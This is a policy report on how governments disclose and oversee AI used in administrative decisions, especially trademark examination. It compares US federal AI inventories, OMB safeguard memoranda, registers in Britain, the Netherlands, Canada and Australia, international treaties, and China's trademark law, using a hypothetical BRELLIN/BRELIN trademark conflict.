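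Outside auditors can also check the figures an office publishes about itself. The semiannual report summarises another audit, from August 2025, which found that the USPTO had left certain patent examination errors out of its annual performance reports. That audit didn't cover trademarks, but it is a reason to have someone independent check the trademark quality figures too.

### Trademark tools in the federal inventory

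Most US federal agencies must publish a yearly inventory of their AI uses. The White House Office of Management and Budget's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) sets out what each entry must cover, including the problem the tool addresses and the tool's output, supplier and data. Agencies must list tools in development, on trial and in regular use. They may withhold details that the law protects, but they may not withhold information to hide inefficiency or avoid embarrassment.

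Commerce listed 57 uses in the *2024 Federal AI Use Case Inventory* (2025) and classed none as affecting rights or safety, the categories used before "high-impact". According to Stewart, eight of the department's uses that year were the USPTO's. For 2025, AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, which rebuilds the government's data file, ranks twelve agencies by their number of high-impact systems. Those twelve account for 443 of the 445 systems. Commerce isn't among them, and the lowest-ranked agency has one system, so Commerce had at most one.

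Agencies had to publish their 2025 inventories by 28 January 2026. The USPTO released Class ACT and its trademark image search after that, so an inventory published on time could have shown them only as projects in development or being tested. OMB encourages agencies to update their inventories during the year but generally doesn't require it, so a tool can process hundreds of thousands of applications before the next inventory lists it as in use.

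The U.S. Department of Commerce has since renamed its list the *Super Intelligence Use Cases Inventory*, after an executive order of September 2026 directed agencies to adopt the new term. An applicant who searches for "artificial intelligence" may have more trouble finding it.

Scout may not need its own entry. The 2025 rules let agencies report twenty common uses of commercial AI collectively, including drafting documents, summarising long reports and searching agency information, which is roughly what Scout does. The agency must still list high-impact uses separately, but otherwise one line about first drafts could cover both a press release and part of a trademark refusal.

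The owner of BRELIN could not learn from even a complete entry how often a tool misses conflicts, because the form has no field for accuracy. For high-impact systems in full use, the agency answers multiple-choice questions about whether it tested the system and whether it completed an impact assessment. It must describe the potential impacts but doesn't have to attach the test results or the assessment. Some descriptions contain almost no information. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) found an FBI tool whose output was listed only as "text".

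The USPTO does publish some assessments in full. In March 2026 a Commerce privacy official signed the USPTO's *Privacy Impact Assessment for the Patent Search AI (PSAI)* (2026), which covers the patent search tool that the auditors had examined. A privacy assessment deals with the personal information a system handles and isn't designed to show whether the system finds the right documents.

### The deadline of 3 April 2026

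Federal agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put the required safeguards around their high-impact AI or stop using it. Commerce had published a plan the previous September, by Epley (2025), in *Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-25-21*, who was both its chief information officer and its chief AI officer. After the deadline, reporters asked 28 agencies what they had done. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes very different responses:

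| Agency | What it did or reported |
|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Completed the safeguard fields for 90 high-impact uses. Retired four others or moved them back to development |
| Labor | Reported that its one high-impact use complied, and that it had paused or ended any use that didn't |
| NASA | Said its one high-impact use had proper safeguards, though its inventory showed unfinished monitoring plans and no completed independent review |
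| State | Retired one high-impact pilot. Its other two entries had no information about appeals |
| Energy | Reclassified two Microsoft Copilot tools as not high-impact |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Reclassified a records management system. Its remaining high-impact use didn't yet meet every requirement |
| Commerce, Health, Homeland Security, Justice, Transportation | Posted no update and didn't reply |

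The Commerce Department may have had no high-impact systems in use, in which case it had no safeguards to report. But outsiders couldn't tell that from a missing update, and the department could have clarified it in one sentence.

Agencies that move an AI system to a lower risk category aren't necessarily evading the rules. A general writing assistant at a laboratory, for example, is unlikely to be the principal basis for a decision about anyone's rights. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) matched more than 1,000 uses between the 2024 and 2025 inventories. Of those that agencies had classed as affecting rights or safety in 2024, 175 were still in the top category a year later and 32 were not. Another eight uses moved up. The downgraded systems included tools that sort threats reported to FBI field offices. In more than half of the 32 cases,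 the agency's reason was that the output wasn't the principal basis for a decision.

Agencies also used a newer label for 110 systems that federal policy presumes to be high-impact but that they decided were not. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the previous administration's AI policy, told FedScoop (*Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*) that it would be much easier to ask whether a system is part of the decision-making process. A conflict score for BRELLIN would clearly meet that test, and nobody would have to argue about how heavily the examiner relied on it. The drawback is that the test might also cover the spelling checker an examiner uses to write the refusal.

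The published data on safeguards have large gaps. By AI Analytics' count, agencies reported an established appeal process for only 16 of the 445 high-impact systems and left the field blank for 317. These figures overstate the gap, because agencies have to complete the safeguard fields only for systems in full use, and the 445 include others. Brookings looked at deployed systems alone and still found that more than 85% lacked at least some of the required information, though this figure may not reflect every change agencies made in April. Some agencies may also have an appeal process that they didn't report.

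The inventories' totals are also unreliable. NASA's list grew from 18 uses to 425 in a year, mainly because the agency began to include research projects. GAO had earlier recommended that fifteen agencies add missing information to their inventories and bring them into line with the guidance. Some agencies still don't give each system a permanent identifier, so a renamed tool can look like a new one.

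### Registers in other countries

Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard has a more useful form, with space in the detailed part of each record for the tool's performance, the human role in the decision and how to appeal. The standard covers tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or that deal with the public directly. The British trademark office's pre-apply service, which shows applicants similar marks before they file, seems to be the kind of tool the standard was meant for. Coverage has been the weak point. The government made the records mandatory for departments in February 2024, but parliament's Public Accounts Committee found that only 33 had been published by January 2025.

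The Dutch government opened its algorithm register in December 2022 and has since listed many more systems, including simple rule-based ones as well as AI. But in October 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit reported that central government bodies had told it about 433 AI systems, of which only about 5% were in the register. The register also doesn't necessarily cover the Benelux Office for Intellectual Property, which would register a Dutch bakery's trademark, because that office belongs to an international organisation of three countries. National registers don't necessarily cover the EUIPO or the European Patent Office either.

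Canada publishes the most about each system it assesses. Before departments start using a system, they must release the results of its Algorithmic Impact Assessment, including their answers to the questionnaire. Outsiders can see which answers lowered the score and challenge them. In November 2025 the government added a general AI register with more than 400 systems, while departments had published only a few dozen impact assessments. The difference doesn't measure non-compliance, because many of the registered systems don't help make administrative decisions and need no assessment. Researchers can still compare the register with the published assessments to find systems to examine.

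Australia's new disclosure duty starts on 10 December 2026, under amendments to the Privacy Act. Organisations covered by the act, including federal agencies, must describe certain automated decisions in their privacy policies. The duty applies when a program makes a decision, or does something substantially and directly related to making it, and three further facts are present together:

- The organisation arranged for the program to do this.
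- The decision could significantly affect an individual's rights or interests.
- The program uses personal information about that individual.

The policy must list the kinds of decisions and the kinds of personal information involved. The list includes some decisions that software only supports, which is an improvement on laws that cover only full automation. But a tool that compares BRELLIN with BRELIN may use no personal information, so IP Australia could leave it out. A fraud detector that examined the baker's address and filing history would be much more likely to need listing. Since February 2025, most Australian federal agencies have also had to publish a general statement about their use of AI, but the statement can be accurate without describing any particular tool in detail.

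Finland's PRH publishes deployment decisions that are unusually specific for a registration office, but they cover rule-based software. A record for a trained search tool would also need test results.

### An entry for the BRELLIN search tool

A useful register entry would let an applicant, a competitor or a journalist work out whether the tool could have affected a particular decision. The following sketch uses an invented office, dates and results. Its last column compares the sketch with the 2025 American form.

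| Subject | Public entry | On the American form? |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and output | Finds earlier marks that resemble a new word or logo. Returns a ranked list | Yes |
| Role in the decision | Examiners see the list before they decide. They must run a second search only for logos | No separate field |
| Supplier and version | Supplier's name. Version 4.2, in use since 5 October 2026 | Supplier and start date, but not version |
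| Test results | In September 2026, version 4.2 placed 936 of 1,000 known conflicts in the first 100 results: 392 of 400 based on spelling, 285 of 300 on sound, 81 of 100 on meaning and 178 of 200 on images | Only whether testing took place, for deployed high-impact uses |
| Known weaknesses | Often misses marks that share a meaning but no letters | No separate field |
| Past faults | Version 4.1 ignored double letters from 2 March to 5 October 2026. The office is repeating 18,400 searches | No |
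| Human checks | Reviewers repeat 300 searches a month by another method. In September they found six missed conflicts | Only whether monitoring exists, for deployed high-impact uses |
| Contact and remedies | The name of the responsible official's post, an address for reporting missed marks, and links to the opposition and cancellation procedures | An address, and whether an appeal process exists for deployed high-impact uses |

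The line about past faults would help the owner of BRELIN most. If the office had accepted BRELLIN in June, the owner could see that the tool was ignoring double letters at the time and ask the office to repeat the search. The office could also alert everyone whose registered mark has a double letter, or would match another mark if it had one, without waiting for them to read the register.

Publishing weaknesses carries some risk. An applicant who learned that version 4.1 ignored double letters could choose a name to exploit this. The office should therefore fix or work around such a fault before describing it publicly, and set a deadline so that repairs don't delay disclosure indefinitely. For fraud detection tools, the office could publish only the number of applications the software flagged and the number its staff later cleared.

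### Paperwork without consequences

Critics can fairly object that such records add paperwork without improving the software. A small office could easily spend more time describing its search tool than testing it. An agency can also leave fields blank, answer "yes" without giving evidence, or move a tool into a category with fewer questions. The USPTO accepted the inspector general's criticism but had implemented none of the recommendations five months later.

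The April deadline provides some evidence against the objection. Veterans Affairs withdrew four high-impact uses from service, and Labor reported pausing or ending any that failed the standard. Unlike an ordinary inventory update, the deadline required agencies to stop using systems that lacked the safeguards. That requirement also gave agencies a reason to reclassify systems as not high-impact, so stronger consequences need closer checks on reclassification.

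Incomplete records can still help people who know how to use them. The inspector general's team compared the USPTO's internal list of AI tools with the public one and had the office resolve the discrepancies. Brookings could find the 32 systems whose labels had been downgraded only because agencies had published two years of entries. Ordinary applicants benefit less directly, since few will read an inventory.

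An office could fill in its register entry from records it should already keep. If it tested the tool before accepting it, it has the test results, and the version number is in the search log. If staff can't answer a question from existing records, the office has found a gap in its own controls. The office could also delay using a new version until the public entry is up to date, which would give the team that wants the tool a reason to complete the entry.

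An independent auditor should then check a sample of entries against the systems they describe. If a fifth of the entries in a large register were materially wrong, an auditor who checked 15 at random would have about a 96% chance of finding at least one. Checking 15 entries is a modest amount of work for a government. The auditor would need access to test data and search logs, and the agency should have to correct any materially wrong entry or suspend the tool by a fixed date.

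## How rules are set and spread between countries

How long a safeguard lasts depends on who made the rule behind it. Veterans Affairs withdrew four AI systems from use because of a deadline in a White House memorandum, which a later budget director can replace without asking Congress.

### Statutes, rulings, memoranda and office policies

Statutes usually take the longest to change. Loeb & Loeb's *China's 2026 Trademark Law Revision* (2026) traces the new Chinese law from a public draft in January 2023 to a second in December 2025 and adoption in June 2026. The delay protects applicants from sudden changes but also preserves old wording. American law still refers to "the examiner in charge of the registration of marks", a phrase Congress wrote eighty years ago.

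A court ruling settles what a statute means until a higher court disagrees or the legislature amends it. *SCHUFA* binds courts throughout the EU, but a new Article 22 of the GDPR could reduce its effect. An agency's reading of a statute carries less weight than a court ruling. After *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), American courts no longer defer to an agency's interpretation of an unclear statute. The USPTO therefore couldn't settle by itself whether one official can "cause" every examination that software performs.

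A memorandum binds the agencies it addresses. An office's own policy binds mainly its staff, but it can have some legal force. In *Dansk Rørindustri* (2005), the EU's Court of Justice held that an authority that publishes rules about its future conduct can't depart from them in a particular case without good reasons. A promise in a speech is much harder to enforce. The EUIPO's director made such a promise, that people will make final decisions, and the EU Trade Mark Regulation supports it by making examiners responsible.

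Fewer people also take part in setting office policies than in making legislation. The British attorneys' institute CITMA has a rotating place at meetings of the EUIPO's management board and contributed to the office's Strategic Plan 2030. Attorneys know where the procedures fail, so the office has good reason to listen to them, but a bakery that files only one trademark has no place at these meetings.

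### From M-24-10 to M-25-21

The Biden administration issued memorandum M-24-10 in March 2024. It required federal agencies to adopt safeguards by 1 December 2024 for AI that affected people's rights or safety, or stop using it. The Trump administration replaced the memorandum with M-25-21 in April 2025.

Much of the old memorandum survived, including most of the minimum practices, the waiver system and the "principal basis" test. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, told FedScoop that this continuity showed widespread support for safeguards.

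The new memorandum dropped three duties that M-24-10 had attached to AI affecting people's rights:

- Agencies had to notify individuals when the use of AI led to an adverse decision about them.
- Agencies had to look specifically for algorithmic discrimination and reduce it.
- Where practicable, agencies had to let people opt out in favour of a human alternative. M-25-21 has a similar provision only for pilots.

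The loss of notice could matter most to a baker who trades in her own name. But M-24-10 never clearly covered trademark refusals, so she may have lost only the chance to argue that she was entitled to notice.

The change also delayed the remaining safeguards. Vought gave agencies until 3 April 2026 to document them, sixteen months after the original deadline. Agencies can further weaken a memorandum by waiving its requirements for individual systems, although FedScoop found very few waivers in April. In one, the Energy Department waived independent review for a document search tool that it didn't class as high-impact.

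Congress has made parts of this system more durable. The AI in Government Act of 2020 requires the White House budget office to issue guidance on agencies' use of AI and update it every two years. An executive order President Trump issued in December 2020 started the public inventories, and a 2022 statute required them for five years. A new president can rewrite the safeguards but can't abolish the guidance or the inventories while those statutes apply.

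### Treaties that bind governments

The 1994 TRIPS agreement contains the most widely binding international rules on trademark decisions, and they don't mention computers. It sets minimum standards for intellectual property in members of the World Trade Organization. Articles 41 and 62 require fair registration procedures. Decisions on the merits should "preferably" be in writing and give reasons, and offices may base them only on evidence that the parties had a chance to address. An office that refused BRELLIN because of a secret conflict score would have trouble meeting the last requirement. But only governments can bring a WTO dispute, and few would bring one over a single bakery's trademark.

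Under the Madrid system for extending a trademark abroad, an office that refuses protection must send the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) a statement of its grounds, normally within 12 or 18 months. The owner then has the same remedies as someone who applied to that office directly.

The Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence is the first binding treaty specifically about AI, but it isn't in force. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, is separate from the EU. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* listed 21 signatories by October 2026, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan. Australia, South Korea and China had not signed. The only ratification was the EU's, on 15 May 2026.

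According to the Council of Europe, the treaty takes effect a little over three months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three Council of Europe members. The EU isn't a member, so its ratification doesn't count towards the three. If four more signatories, including three members, ratified in December 2026, the treaty would take effect on 1 April 2027.

Once in force, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence would require governments to ensure accountability when public bodies' use of AI harms human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Governments would have to assess risks, provide effective oversight and let people complain to a competent authority. Where AI could significantly affect human rights, people would need enough information to contest a decision "made or substantially informed by" the system. That wording covers an examiner's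 refusal based on an AI score, which the GDPR may not cover because its rule applies to decisions based "solely" on automated processing.

A trademark applicant would still have to show a significant effect on a human right. In *Anheuser-Busch v. Portugal* (2007), a dispute over the name Budweiser, the European Court of Human Rights held that the right to property can protect a trademark application. The company lost on other grounds, but BRELLIN's owner could still cite the ruling. However, the convention leaves governments a lot of room in how they carry it out. When the EU ratified the convention, it declared that it would apply it to private companies through the AI Act. If the EU relied on that Act for public bodies too, trademark applicants would gain little, because trademark examination is not on the Act's high-risk list.

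### Recommendations and resolutions

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, recommends that people who develop or operate AI be accountable for its proper functioning and keep its decisions traceable. Its 2025 report *Governing with Artificial Intelligence* examines how governments use AI in their core work. Neither the recommendation nor the report binds a trademark office, but the OECD has still influenced binding law. The EU AI Act and the Council of Europe convention define an AI system in nearly the same words as the OECD does. Governments may adopt a definition more readily than a duty because adopting a definition requires little of them.

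WIPO collects examples of AI projects at IP offices and brings the offices together. Its index covered projects at more than 25 offices, according to Nurton's 2025 article for the EUIPO, *Transformation of IP Offices through responsible use of AI*. Such an index helps an office find others that have tried the same tool, but it doesn't establish who should be responsible for a mistake.

The five largest trademark offices, those of the United States, the EU, Japan, China and South Korea, cooperate through a group called TM5. At their annual meeting in October 2025, they agreed to hold an expert meeting on IT tools, including AI (Japan Patent Office, *JPO Participates in the Annual Meeting of the Five Trademark Offices (TM5)*, 2025). In May 2026 they scheduled that meeting for June, to exchange information about each office's AI projects (Japan Patent Office, *JPO Participates in Five Trademark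 Offices (TM5) Mid-Term Meeting*, 2026). Neither account mentions an agreement about responsibility for decisions. The group was due to meet again in Guangzhou in November 2026.

The European Patent Office's *Artificial intelligence in focus at meeting of world's five largest patent offices* reports that the heads of those offices agreed in June 2026 to strengthen cooperation on using AI to improve services and examination. The agreement is about using AI, and offices can agree on that more easily than on who is at fault when it fails.

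In May 2025 the International Trademark Association (INTA), a private body, adopted principles under which people must make the final decision on whether to register, invalidate or revoke a right (INTA, 2025). But INTA's summary also says such decisions "should involve human oversight", a weaker standard that an office might meet by reviewing a monthly sample of automatic refusals.

The International Federation of Intellectual Property Attorneys (FICPI) was clearer that October. Its *Human-centric use of AI in the IP system* (2025) urges offices to have at least one competent human examiner make every substantive decision. It bases this on the right to be heard, which it interprets as a right to be heard by a competent person. It also urges offices to be open about using AI in searches, where a tool could leave BRELIN off the list. Attorneys have an interest in keeping human examiners because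 they earn their living by arguing cases before them, but openness about AI would also help applicants who have no attorney.

These resolutions can influence an office without binding it. INTA uses its separate *Guidelines for Trademark Examination* (2025) as a baseline when it advises offices and trains people, and considers them especially useful where examination is still developing. A small office might therefore follow an association's standard before its own legislature has discussed the subject.

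### Rules that arrive with a tool

Offices can also import a rule by accident when they adopt software. A search tool ranks results and needs a cutoff. If it hides every mark with a similarity score below 70, an examiner who relies on it will treat 70 as the threshold for considering a conflict, even though no legislator chose that number.

TMview, the EUIPO's free search service, combines records from many offices, so a business that wants to sell abroad can search them all at once instead of checking each register separately. Nurton reports that in 2023 the EUIPO extended its image search to the other four TM5 offices, which let users compare a logo with more than 57 million others within seconds. Nurton doesn't give a similarity cut-off or say how often the search misses conflicts.

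Errors in the underlying records can also spread between countries. If Class ACT put BRELIN's cakes in the wrong class and the USPTO passed that class on to TMview, someone in Portugal who searched only Class 30 would not find the trademark.

Article 152 of the EU Trade Mark Regulation requires the EU Intellectual Property Office (EUIPO) and national offices to cooperate to align their practices and tools, including through common examination standards and connected databases. The EUIPO can spend up to 15% of its yearly revenue on this cooperation. National offices can legally opt out of a project if they explain why in writing, but a small office that can't afford to build its own search tool may have little choice in practice.

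Nurton also describes EUIPO plans for AI that compares signs, compares goods and helps draft decisions, leaving examiners to concentrate on "verification and validation". If national offices later adopted the same drafting tool, they could end up using the same reasoning about whether trademarks are likely to be confused, as well as the same search results.

Language differences are one reason for trademark offices to be careful when sharing a tool that compares names. Italian speakers hold a double consonant longer than a single one, which distinguishes *pala* (shovel) from *palla* (ball), so they may hear a difference between BRELLIN and BRELIN that English speakers don't. A tool that ignores double letters could suit an Irish examiner but overstate the conflict between these names for an Italian one. Each office should therefore test a shared tool on disputes from its own country and set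 its own cut-off.

Offices that share a tool are also more likely to miss the same conflict. Suppose BRELIN is registered in three countries, the bakery applies for BRELLIN in all three, and each office's tool misses 5% of such conflicts. If the tools fail independently, all three will miss BRELIN about once in 8,000 cases (0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05). If the offices use the same tool with the same settings, it could happen once in 20. With separate tools, at least one office would almost certainly find the conflict, and the bakery would learn that it may have a problem in the other two countries.

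An office that receives software from another public body may have no contractual right to the search records. It still has to answer for its refusals, so it needs a written agreement covering records, versions and faults, even when the tool is free.

### China's new law and instant approvals

China's revised trademark law has no clause on automated decisions. Article 13 requires the trademark office to develop "intelligent" public services, but doesn't authorise software to decide applications. In July 2026 the office's deputy head, Rui Wenbiao, said the office would use AI to improve the quality and efficiency of intellectual property work during the five-year plan for 2026 to 2030, the Beijing News reported.

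Article 84 of the law lists forms of abuse of power, neglect of duty and favouritism for which officials are to be disciplined. One is approving a mark that doesn't meet the conditions, with harmful results. The list doesn't mention wrongful refusals, though its final item covers other conduct that deserves discipline. An official who is unsure about a system's output could therefore feel safer refusing BRELLIN than approving it.

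If the office refuses, Article 37 gives the bakery 15 days to ask the same office for a review, which should normally take no more than nine months. The bakery then has 30 days to go to court. Article 37 requires the refusal to be in writing but doesn't mention reasons, whereas Article 46 requires reasons when the office rejects the transfer of a mark. For refused applications, the duty to give reasons has been in the implementing regulations, which the government is now revising.

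Those regulations could settle many questions about automation. In September 2026 Legal Daily reported plans for a closed meeting at which selected agencies, law firms and brand owners would comment on the regulations. Automated decisions were not among the listed topics, which were animated trademarks, supervision of trademark agents, and the office's power to cancel marks on its own initiative after three years without use.

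Automation might matter most for the cancellation power, because Article 57 leaves the detailed procedure to the trademark office. Mainland China had more than 49.8 million valid registrations at the end of 2025, according to Xinhua's *China Revises Trademark Law* (2026). If software flagged only 1% of them as unused, almost 500,000 marks would be at risk, and many owners might struggle to find old invoices in time. The office should have evidence of non-use before it cancels a mark, because a missing reply proves very little, as Robodebt showed.

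Local governments have gone much further than the trademark office in automating approvals. Shenzhen began "instant approval" of some applications in 2018, and an official told China Daily in 2020 that the system examined and approved them without human intervention. By then about 95% of the city's licensing applications were made online, though these were not necessarily decided automatically. Instant approval works best when the city can check every condition against its own databases, which it couldn't do for a trademark question such as whether shoppers are likely to confuse two bakeries.

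National guidance on large AI models is more cautious. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models* (2025), issued jointly with the state planning agency, give these models a "supportive" role. This doesn't necessarily conflict with instant approval, which can run on fixed rules. The guidelines call for warnings about the models' limits, labels on their output and reasonable measures to keep it accurate. The suggested measures include manual review, automatic controls and checking one model against another, so an agency could argue that it had followed the guidelines without having a person read each result.

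Under the guidelines, county governments should also, in principle, use the models of the government above them instead of building their own. This saves money and gives counties access to better systems than they could afford, but an error in a provincial model could affect every county that uses it. One district in Shenzhen has tried to make responsibility clear by giving each of its AI "digital employees" a human guardian, who is answerable if it goes wrong. This arrangement is fair only if the guardian can change or stop the system.

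Chinese scholars favor setting conditions on automation over simply allowing or forbidding it. 伏 (2025), in *人工智能时代全自动化行政容许性的类型化建构*, proposes different conditions for different kinds of decision. Notice and consent could be enough where the law leaves no discretion, but systems based on machine learning would need stricter statutory authority. 施 (2022), in *自动化行政中的人工干预机制*, studied automation in policing and found that machines had come to control officers as well as citizens. 施 wants human intervention designed into such systems from the start.

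Article 24 of China's Personal Information Protection Law already lets individuals demand an explanation of an automated decision that greatly affects their rights, and refuse a decision made only by automated means. The law also applies to government bodies. As in Europe, these rights might help a baker who trades in her own name, but they would not cover her company.

### Seven jurisdictions compared

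The table covers a refusal to register a trademark and omits the extra duties that apply to high-impact or high-risk AI, except Canada's.

| Place | May a computer decide alone? | Must a person review? | What must the office explain? | Who hears an appeal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Doubtful. The statute refers to an examiner | An examiner must at least cause the examination | The reasons for refusal | The Trademark Trial and Appeal Board, then a federal court |
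| European Union | No | Yes. An examiner or the Opposition Division decides | The reasons, based on evidence the parties could address | The Boards of Appeal, then the General Court |
| United Kingdom | No express power in the trademark statute | No express duty, but individuals can request human intervention after a significant automated decision | The reasons for the decision | A senior lawyer called an Appointed Person, or a court |
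| Australia | Yes, under an arrangement made by the registrar | No. The registrar may replace an incorrect decision | The grounds, before the applicant's chance to be heard | The Federal Court |
| Canada | No, according to officials | Yes, because only the registrar may decide | The objections and reasons. From Level II, also the system's role | The Federal Court |
| South Korea | No, without a statute that permits it | Yes. An examiner decides | The grounds, with a chance to reply | The Intellectual Property Trial and Appeal Board, then the Patent Court |
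| China | No express power in the trademark law | No express duty, but individuals can refuse a significant decision made only by software | The reasons, under the implementing regulations | The same office on review, then a court |

The countries agree most that decisions must come with reasons and a right of appeal, both of which trademark law required long before AI. They differ much more on whether a person must decide. Australia and Canada both give the decision to a registrar, but Australia's parliament let the registrar use a computer to make it, while Canadian officials believe their registrar can't.

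### One standard or several

A business that uses one brand in many countries has good reason to want a common standard. If the bakery files BRELLIN in all seven places, it may have to ask about software in seven different ways, and some offices may not have kept the search records. Large companies can pay local lawyers to deal with this. Speakers on an INTA panel about misinformation said that fragmented technology regulation in general burdens entrepreneurs and small firms. A common standard would also benefit suppliers, because they could build one logging system that satisfies every office.

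The first argument for national variation is that the software has to apply different laws. American examiners refuse marks that conflict with earlier ones, but the EUIPO waits for the earlier owner to oppose, so a missed search result has different consequences. Buyers also speak different languages, and constitutions differ on who may exercise public power. Variation lets countries learn from each other too. Finland has years of experience with published deployment decisions, and Australia's results, if published, could show whether a broad power to automate leads to more errors.

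A standard that every office must accept may also be weak. The TM5 offices have so far agreed to exchange information about AI, which none of them has much reason to oppose. Australia would find it difficult to accept a binding rule that a person must decide every refusal, and a rule allowing automatic refusals would conflict with EU law.

Even without settling that dispute, offices could agree to keep the same kind of search records and to tell applicants if software contributed to a refusal. Each office could still set its own cut-offs and decide which cases need a person.

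The Madrid system would be a practical place to start, since all seven jurisdictions belong to it and already send refusals through WIPO. A refusal based on an earlier mark must already identify that mark. WIPO's members could add two lines to the standard form, one naming the search tool and its version, the other naming the official the applicant can ask about them.
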